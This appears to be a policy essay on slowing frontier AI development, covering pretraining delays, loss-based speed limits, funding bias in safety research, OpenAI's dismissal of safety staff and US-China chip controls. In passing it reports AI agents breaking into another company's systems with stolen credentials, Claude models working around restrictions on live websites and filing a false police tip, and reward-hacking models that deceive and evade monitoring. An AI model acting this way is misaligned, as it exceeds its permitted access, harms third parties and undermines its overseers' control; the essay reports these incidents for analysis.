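On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights from theft. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to projects such as alignment. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI had paused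 parts of its training for two weeks that summer, but only after its models broke into the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face.

The delay does not affect the models that Anthropic already sells, so the company loses little income immediately. The greater harm is to its position against competitors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei describing six weeks as "very substantial" when American companies are so close together. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest competitor, the delay could erase half of its lead.

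In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, that the delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is small because Anthropic delayed only one stage of training, and researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait.

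The forecasters are not neutral. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that they want to delay superintelligence until 2040, and Lifland's article calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. Their estimate also leaves out part of Anthropic's aim. If six weeks of security work prevented the theft of a dangerous model, the delay would have been worthwhile even if it had not postponed anything. But the estimate does show that a delay can be expensive for one company and still give the rest of the world very little extra time.

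Anthropic's second commitment may do more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop better ones. Amodei suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build the next. Lifland's group estimates that if developers kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

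Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reach similar results for superintelligence. They estimate that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model of progress, so their results do not independently confirm the earlier ones. They explain that the delay is limited because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei hopes that slowing down could give alignment work "an extra year or two", but on these estimates his waiting period would add much less time.

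### A speed limit based on perplexity

To slow down together, companies need a way to measure their progress. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between four equally likely ones. A better model might have a perplexity of 3. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which also falls as predictions improve.

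Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, summarises the plan, under which each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. A week after Pachocki's article, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Altman said the limits could rise as safety measures improved. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, was unimpressed to hear this from the head of a leading AI company, and wished there were "someone who could do something about it".

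Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him admitting that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. On 4 December Kaplan responded "in kind" with Anthropic's figures. This looks like a small race to the top, but OpenAI started it, so other companies can evidently set an example too. That weakens the argument that the industry needs Anthropic in the lead.

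Kaplan praised loss as a research tool but objected to using it as a limit. He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. This is the second stage of training, in which a model learns to write code, solve problems and act as an assistant by earning rewards. Loss describes a model before that stage. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, an article on the Chinese site Sina, gives some of the figures behind the objection, including scores on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability:

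| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet rose from 130 to 140 on the index with almost the same loss.

Reinforcement learning also gives models more opportunity for reward hacking. The Sina article cites Anthropic research from 2025 in which models that learned to cheat at programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. A limit that moved companies' effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning could therefore make such failures more common. Kaplan wants any limits to account for how capable a model is after all its training and how well it can evade monitoring.

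His objections are strong against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed combining loss with other measurements. A limit on loss would probably also slow progress somewhat. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download and found that models with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best models overall. If this holds for frontier companies, a strict limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it holds, because companies facing such a limit would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

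Both companies would give something up under a common limit, but each would lose less than if it slowed down alone. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". OpenAI would also gain influence if its preferred measure were adopted, and Anthropic would benefit if the limits reflected the broader tests that its scientists favour. How much each company would give up under a limit on loss depends on how much its next model relies on pretraining, which outsiders do not know. Companies further behind might gain the most, since they could catch up while the leaders waited.

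## Whether company money and employment distort safety findings

Anyone comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models by loss has to rely on figures the companies produced themselves. Frontier companies also supply much of the research on how dangerous their models are, and their money may distort it. Researchers have studied this kind of distortion most closely in medicine.

### What a measured funding effect looks like

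*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review from the medical evidence network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared manufacturers' studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, so if 50 out of 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 manufacturers' studies would. They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Only four papers compared findings about harms, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

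By most standard checks, the company studies were as well conducted as the others. They were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment), but their conclusions matched their own results less often. A reader who checked only the quality of the methods would have missed the bias.

More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. But the difference might arise because companies pay for trials of better drugs.

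*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different sponsors. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials funded by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial. Most of the difference arose because trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug did well, while trial design explained little of it. The effect shrank after 2005, when leading journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance.

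The effect of funding on findings is unusually easy to study in medicine. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* points out that most trial reports declare who paid, and that trials in the same area are often similar enough to combine. Technology research is less open about funding. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) counted more than a thousand people named as funding recipients on Meta's research blog, but only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. The gap is only suggestive, because one figure counts people and the other counts papers.

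No study like Oostrom's appears to exist for AI safety. One should be possible, since two teams can test exactly the same model, whereas two groups of doctors treat different patients. A researcher could collect cases where a developer and an outside group ran similar tests on one model, and check whether the developer's results were more often reassuring. The researcher would also need to know about unpublished tests. For now the evidence is indirect, and it is stronger for some kinds of distortion than for others.

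### Which questions companies study

A company can distort the overall picture by studying some harms and ignoring others, even if it doesn't influence any individual result. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked for this by comparing the topics that companies and universities publish on. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to help classify 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability. They also searched all the titles and abstracts for words related to risks in everyday use, such as "clinician", "disinformation" and "addictive". When a paper had authors at several institutions, they gave each institution credit for its share.

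Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers touched on these risks, so universities neglected them nearly as much as companies did. The balance varies a good deal by subject, though:

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
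| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and reward hacking | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

Companies published relatively little on misinformation, which mostly hurts people other than their customers, and relatively more on errors, which put customers off, as one would expect if commercial interests guided their choices. But the table includes every paper that used the relevant words, and only 26% of the medical ones were safety research, so many of the rest may have been about useful applications. Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety than universities did, 16% compared with 12%.

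Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps partly on profit and partly on an "ideology" of existential risk, but their counts cannot separate the two. Cost may matter as well, since researchers will tend to choose questions that are cheap to study, whoever employs them. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. One interviewee said that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another had planned a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI, but had to abandon it after losing a grant.

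Companies can also influence what universities study. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. They found that more than half of the AI faculty whose funding they could trace at four leading universities had received money from large technology companies. They did not show whether these academics reached different conclusions from those without such funding.

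Bak-Coleman and colleagues explain how funding could change a field's conclusions even if every researcher in it were honest. Scientists who study the same problem use different methods, and a company can give money to those whose methods tend to produce results it likes. The funded scientists then publish more, win promotion and review other people's work. This happened in research on drugs for irregular heartbeats, where companies supported scientists whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe. Detecting this kind of bias would require comparing the researchers a company funded with those it turned down, because looking for misconduct by individuals would not reveal it.

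### Who gets access to models and data

Some research is impossible without a company's permission, and the company may attach conditions. Bak-Coleman and colleagues take most of their examples from social media, including a 2020 study by Meta and academics of how Meta's platforms affected the US election. Meta had to approve the design of every experiment, and the study's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content while the study was running. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to factories only while someone is measuring the pollution. Meta may well have wanted to protect the election rather than its reputation, but either way the academics were studying a platform with less harmful content than usual.

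AI researchers are better off in one respect, because anyone can send questions to a released model and record the answers, for example to check whether it will explain how to make a weapon. But Strauss and colleagues point out that outsiders normally cannot see how millions of people use the model, which failures they report, or what the company's internal tests found. If a company says that very few users have asked its model for help with weapons, nobody else can check that claim.

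Even so, Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not want companies and universities to cut ties, because working with a company is sometimes the only way to get the data. They would rather journals and readers treat a company's permission as a possible source of bias. How much access outside evaluators should have is a separate institutional question.

### What companies leave unpublished

Oostrom could measure the effect of missing publications because earlier researchers had collected unpublished trials from registries, regulators and drug companies, partly through freedom of information requests. AI safety has no comparable collection, so outsiders learn about unpublished findings mainly through leaks.

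The leaks from social media companies are worrying. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe documents that four Meta employees gave the US Congress to support their claim that the company hid research on risks to children. The employees said that Meta had deleted evidence and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data about children who used its virtual reality headsets. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect the children's privacy.

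Evidence about frontier AI is thinner. Strauss and colleagues found some signs that the institutions they studied published fewer AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that DeepMind may be withholding work from competitors. Outsiders cannot tell from the number of papers whether a company is hiding a training method from competitors or a danger from the public. Microsoft's failure to report on what went wrong with Bing Chat is clearer evidence, but it is only one case.

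### Choosing the measure, and safetywashing

Researchers can legitimately measure something in many ways, and a company can choose the ones that suit it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from Meta. When its researchers looked for benefits to users' well-being, they counted a result as significant if the probability of seeing one that large by chance was below 10%. A later election study, which looked for harms, used a stricter test that corrected for the number of comparisons. In that study, people who stopped using the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump. The probability of such a result by chance was 1.5% before the correction and 7.6% after it, so the result did not count as significant, although it would have under the test Meta's researchers had used for benefits.

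The best-known measurement problem is safetywashing, which means presenting work that mainly makes AI more capable or more saleable as progress in safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. They combined 26 chat models' scores on a dozen capability tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, into a single capability score for each model, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to score worse on safety.

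| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on scalable oversight) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoiding stereotypes | −37.3% |
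| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just telling users what they want to hear | −66.8% |

Capability tests have an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so the first four benchmarks in the table are at least as closely tied to general ability as ordinary capability tests are. A company that trained a larger model would probably score higher on them without doing any safety work, and could then advertise the improvement as a safety achievement. Ren and colleagues say Google DeepMind did something like this with another version of BBQ, which has a correlation of 76.8% with capability. BBQ included that version only for comparison.

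An improvement can be valuable even when the correlation is high. Someone who asks a model for medical advice is safer if the model no longer repeats a common myth, even if the improvement came from scale alone. But safety researchers should not get the credit for it. The study doesn't compare companies with anyone else, so it doesn't show that companies choose such benchmarks to mislead. Academics developed some of the benchmarks that scored badly, including ETHICS, whose lead author, Dan Hendrycks, also co-wrote *Safetywashing*, mostly with colleagues from his Center for AI Safety.

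Later work suggests that the correlations depend on how safety is measured. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether each was unsafe. Accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model correctly cleared, calculated from the same answers, had a correlation of only 0.16.

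R-Judge's official score is worse. It combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. A program that called every record unsafe would catch all the unsafe ones, and 52.7% of its warnings would be right, because that is the share of records that are unsafe. Without distinguishing safe records from unsafe ones, it would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that produced usable results.

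The choice of models also affects the results. Wang and colleagues' correlation of 0.16 had been 0.85 when they had tested only nine models. Ren and colleagues' figures might also differ for today's models. It is well established that companies could easily engage in safetywashing, but nobody has measured how often they do.

### Jobs, and the dismissals at OpenAI

Researchers who depend on a company for their income may avoid conclusions it would dislike, even if nobody asks them to. Strauss and colleagues note that experts constantly move between universities and companies, so one could check whether their findings change when they change employers. Most of the existing evidence comes from individual disputes. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left the company after an argument over a paper on the problems of large language models. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say Google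 fired her for refusing to retract it, while Google said she had resigned.

A larger dispute began on 1 October 2026, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently, and he wrote that talking to METR was his job. He said that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR.

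A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They say that they followed the company's rules at the time, and that OpenAI was still writing its investigation policies during the investigation. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can follow the reasoning a model writes out as it works. He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything, according to the letter. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and had asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's models to the press.

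OpenAI disputes this, saying it fired the three researchers for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers at the company.

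Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons. Any company that builds powerful models needs to keep some information secret, for safety as well as profit, and the three researchers have their reputations to defend. Either way, if the remaining staff do not know what their colleagues did wrong, the cautious choice is to talk less to outsiders like METR. The letter says this is already happening. OpenAI or an outside body could check by asking staff or counting how many concerns they raise.

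The letter also contains some evidence in OpenAI's favour. The three write that, until the dismissals, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and the company encouraged them to consult independent experts. They say that 394 OpenAI employees signed the open letter on pacing the frontier. Working for OpenAI evidently didn't keep these people quiet, though the company's head of safety had signed it too.

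### Findings that embarrass the company

Companies sometimes publish bad news about themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI itself revealed the Hugging Face break-in, in which its agents had used stolen credentials. METR's detailed report followed in late August.

On 9 October, the day OpenAI defended the dismissals, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, a model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. One model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

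These reports are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies bury everything unflattering, but they are weaker evidence that companies publish most of what they find. Both incidents involved other people's computers, so they might have become public anyway. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". Evidence of misbehaving models also helps Anthropic's case for strict rules, even when the models are its own.

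The bigger difficulty is that outsiders don't know how many problems a company has found. Suppose two companies each find 20 problems, and one publishes ten while the other publishes two. The first will look five times as dangerous, although the only difference is that it is more honest. If customers and politicians treat every report as a mark against the company, they give it a reason to publish less.

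### Funders and campaigners with other preferences

Five of the 17 researchers whom Bo and colleagues interviewed raised concerns about companies' influence or the quality of their evidence. A manager at a European non-profit said that people trust company scientists too readily, given that companies want their models to seem robust. The interviews don't establish whether these concerns are justified. Fourteen of the interviewees worked or studied at universities and only one worked for a company, and the study was mainly about research with human participants. One interviewee saw the opposite prejudice, saying that people in AI safety assume traditional academics do little of the good research. Another said of a recent conference that "the safety groups have money and presence".

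Outside the companies, much of the money for AI safety research comes from philanthropists. A donor who wants to prevent a catastrophe does not normally profit from a finding that AI is dangerous. But such a donor will tend to fund researchers who already expect to find danger, which can bias a field's findings, just as a drug company can by choosing which scientists to fund. Non-profits also have a financial interest, since they would probably lose grants if the danger turned out to be small. A researcher turned down by Coefficient Giving has few other donors of its size to ask.

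Critics of industry have preferences too. Strauss and colleagues, who recommend that companies disclose more data, work for the AI Disclosures Project, with money from the Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the McGovern Foundation. Ren and colleagues concluded that much research on scalable oversight is really work on capabilities, and noted that scalable oversight was popular with researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Most of Ren's group worked for a non-profit with its own research agenda. Readers can check both papers' methods, and the counts and correlations are useful whatever the researchers hoped to find.

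Biases like these are harder to measure than the effect of a drug company's money. Oostrom looked only at financial incentives, partly because it is clear which drug a company wants to succeed, whereas the preferences of academics and governments are harder to identify. Similarly, if safety research by companies reported less danger than research by non-profits, at least one of the two groups would probably be biased, but the comparison would not show which.

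Opposing biases can partly correct each other. If a company plays down the risk that its model could help someone build a weapon, the company and its critics both have strong reasons to look for mistakes in each other's tests. This works only for dangers that both sides study. Companies have little commercial reason to publish research on how their products spread misinformation, and donors who worry mainly about catastrophe have little reason to pay for it.

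## Whether linking safety to rivalry with China helps or hinders it

Governments, like companies and donors, have their own interests in safety claims. In October 2022 the United States sharply limited China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Some safety researchers count these export controls as a safety measure, because a developer without enough chips cannot build the most dangerous models. Others think the controls, and describing them as a safety measure, have made it harder to work with China, the only other country whose AI companies come close to the American ones.

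### Why an American lead might make AI safer

The simplest argument for linking them is that fewer people should control powerful AI. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a newsletter essay, compares chip controls to nuclear nonproliferation, which has not prevented countries from cooperating on reactor safety and waste. If each of five developers has a 2% chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%, compared with 4% for only two developers. But if those two rush because they fear each other, and each one's chance rises to 5%, the total returns to almost 10%.

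Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, is largely about avoiding a race so close that safety suffers. It describes two versions of the year 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and in the other they are only a few months ahead. Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies would test less before release and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It argues that a long lead would give democracies time to set rules and the United States leverage over Beijing, and it thinks safety talks are most likely to succeed from that position.

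Chips are central to Anthropic's plan. It cites an analysis which found that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese companies keep up by smuggling chips, renting them in other countries, and training their models on the answers of better ones, which is called "distillation". It wants the government to stop all three practices and to promote American AI abroad.

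It also points to China's safety record. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. When US government testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are worrying, but they could justify helping Chinese developers with safety as easily as slowing them down, and Anthropic says it supports both.

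The argument's weak point is that a lead over China helps safety only if somebody uses the extra time for safety. American frontier companies are so closely matched that Anthropic would feel pressure from OpenAI even if every Chinese company were two years behind. The paper's recommendations include no limits on American developers, though Amodei has since asked for some. A national lead would make such limits easier to defend, but it cannot replace them. Anthropic would also profit from the controls it recommends, since they would restrict Chinese companies that compete with it and that it says copy its models.

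### What Ding disputes

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized seven of Anthropic's assumptions in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Several concern speed. Anthropic says a government could deploy a new military ability "in weeks, not years". Ding studied more than ten earlier technologies with many uses and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics.

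If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the case for chip controls changes, because they help early, while China is short of chips, and their main drawback comes later, when China may have built a chip industry that no American rule can reach. One of Ding's readers objected that he hardly considers how fast AI might improve once it helps build its successors. His argument is also weaker for hacking than for armies, because a single team with a model like Mythos could do harm without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. Ding concedes that Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might give Beijing early access to any flaws such a model found.

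Ding is not convinced that a large American lead would make AI safer. He cites Armstrong and colleagues' mathematical model of an AI race, in which extra competitors sometimes increase the danger and sometimes reduce it. He also says tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, especially if countries later want to use the chips to verify agreements. He accepts that the controls may be justified despite this drawback, but faults Anthropic for not mentioning it.

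Supporters and critics of the export controls can both find evidence for their views so far. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point out that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening. Anthropic replies that Chinese companies' own executives name the chip shortage as a main constraint. Both can be right, because the gap might have closed completely without the controls.

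The leverage argument has more serious problems. Lohn (2026) told a US commission on relations with China that cheap Chinese models that anyone can download reduce the influence America would otherwise have as the world's supplier. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from Chatham House, adds that controls on hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. And a control is useful in a negotiation only if Washington is willing to relax it in return for something. Anthropic wants the lead to last, which leaves Washington little to offer.

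### Whether to call the controls "safety"

The Silicon Ranch essay responds to a narrower objection from Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab. According to the essay, she argues that Americans who treat export controls as part of AI safety damage the cause of safety in China and elsewhere. She describes American researchers who told Chinese people about their work on export controls and assumed their listeners would approve.

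Silicon Ranch reconstructs the reasoning behind this mistake:

1. Everyone, whatever their nationality, wants to avoid extinction.
2. The spread of powerful AI makes extinction more likely.
3. Export controls limit that spread.
4. Everyone should therefore support export controls.

The reasoning does not address who keeps the chips. People can agree that it is safer for a few to hold them than for many, and still disagree about who those few should be. Qian quotes a saying, "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's opinions depend on where they sit. Her critic agrees entirely. Both think that chip controls create winners and losers whatever their effect on safety, and that nobody should expect a Chinese scientist to help with them.

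They disagree about how much the controls harm cooperation. Silicon Ranch says that different organisations usually work on controls and on cooperation. The think tank RAND works on controls, for instance, while METR and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI talk to Chinese developers, with some success on safety frameworks. This is a fair point, but it also supports Qian's case. If people in Beijing are more willing to listen to METR because it has nothing to do with chip controls, a label that covers both kinds of work puts that advantage at risk. Someone who believes that controls reduce the danger can still describe them to Chinese colleagues as national security policy.

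Qian's critic also agrees with her that stopping Chinese companies from building frontier models hampers engagement more than necessary. The critic suggests refusing to sell China the chips but letting its companies rent computing power, with some monitoring for dangerous uses. The critic thought the models of the time were not nearly dangerous enough to justify more than that, a judgment that is harder to defend since Mythos. Anthropic wants to stop such renting. It noted in May 2026 that American export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them, and cited a report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. Qian's *Bridge or Border* argues that forcing scientists to choose between the two countries will leave the world less able to withstand shared threats.

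### How the race argument entered American policy

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Within a year Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate that limits on uses such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, called for much more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

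People worried about catastrophe from AI helped bring the argument into government. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that alignment researchers first popularised the idea of computing power as a chokepoint. *Wired* linked several officials to the 2022 controls, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. Coefficient Giving funded both RAND and another think tank where several of these officials had worked. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder.

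Companies and investors then used the race to support whatever they already wanted, according to Transformer:

| Who invoked the race | What they wanted | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir and Scale AI | More military spending on AI | Contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | Defeat of California's SB 1047 | Fewer duties for AI companies |
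| OpenAI | Faster building of data centres, looser copyright rules | Cheaper training |
| Nvidia | Looser chip controls | Sales to China |
| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls | Weaker Chinese competitors |

Nvidia and Anthropic draw opposite conclusions from the AI race with China, so citing that race does not settle much by itself. The argument is also an old sales technique. In 2017 Sam Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

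Chinese policy gives some support to the view that China and the United States are not racing towards the same goal. Transformer notes that the Chinese government's main AI plan does not mention human-level AI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. When Washington allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it, though it was better than any chip they could get at home. A government racing to build superintelligence would probably have welcomed the chips. Still, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build human-level AI, and a country that follows close behind can still do harm with the AI it copies.

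### Would safety rules lose the race?

Opponents of safety laws often say that rules would give China the lead. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander tested this claim by estimating what the rules would cost. He considered laws like California's SB 53, which require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers. He estimated that the testing would cost about $25 million, at most 0.1% of the $25 billion or more that he expected the next generation of models to cost. People who worked at AI companies told him that staff time and delay would bring the total nearer to 1%. He allowed another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits.

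Alexander estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, which he considered worth one to two years. If training costs 2% more, a tenfold advantage becomes a 9.8-fold one. The table converts this into time by assuming that each equal ratio of computing power is worth the same number of days:

| Change | Remaining US advantage | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Training costs 2% more | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
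| Training costs 10% more | 9.1 times | 15 to 30 days |
| Training costs twice as much | 5 times | 4 to 7 months |
| US sells China advanced chips | about 2 times | 8 to 17 months |

The last row uses a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the chips each country would add in 2026. Alexander argues that people who really feared losing to China would worry far more about chip sales than about SB 53. Yet David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, opposed safety rules and favoured selling more chips.

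His percentages are rough guesses, but even if the true slowdown were five times larger, the laws he considered would set America back only about a month. Some other safety proposals could cause longer delays. Gould and Bostock estimated that the 60-day wait Amodei has suggested would delay superintelligence by 126 days. If American models are only several months ahead, as Anthropic believes, a rule that slowed American companies alone could use up much of that lead. The race argument is therefore a weak objection to disclosure and testing, but a much stronger one to long delays by one country. Many people who want a long pause accept this. The campaign group PauseAI, for example, asks mainly for a treaty that China would sign too.

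Some safety rules may help America compete with China. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased models from theft, which also makes the models harder for Chinese spies to steal. Tags that show where a chip is could help enforce a future treaty and catch smugglers now.

### The June order

On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, extending export controls from chips to finished models. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for any such access and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). He cited laws on civilian technology that a hostile country's military intelligence could use. Officials had given Anthropic only spoken evidence of a way to bypass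 Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

The order was also new in law. The law firm Mayer Brown's note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had told companies in three published opinions that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued.

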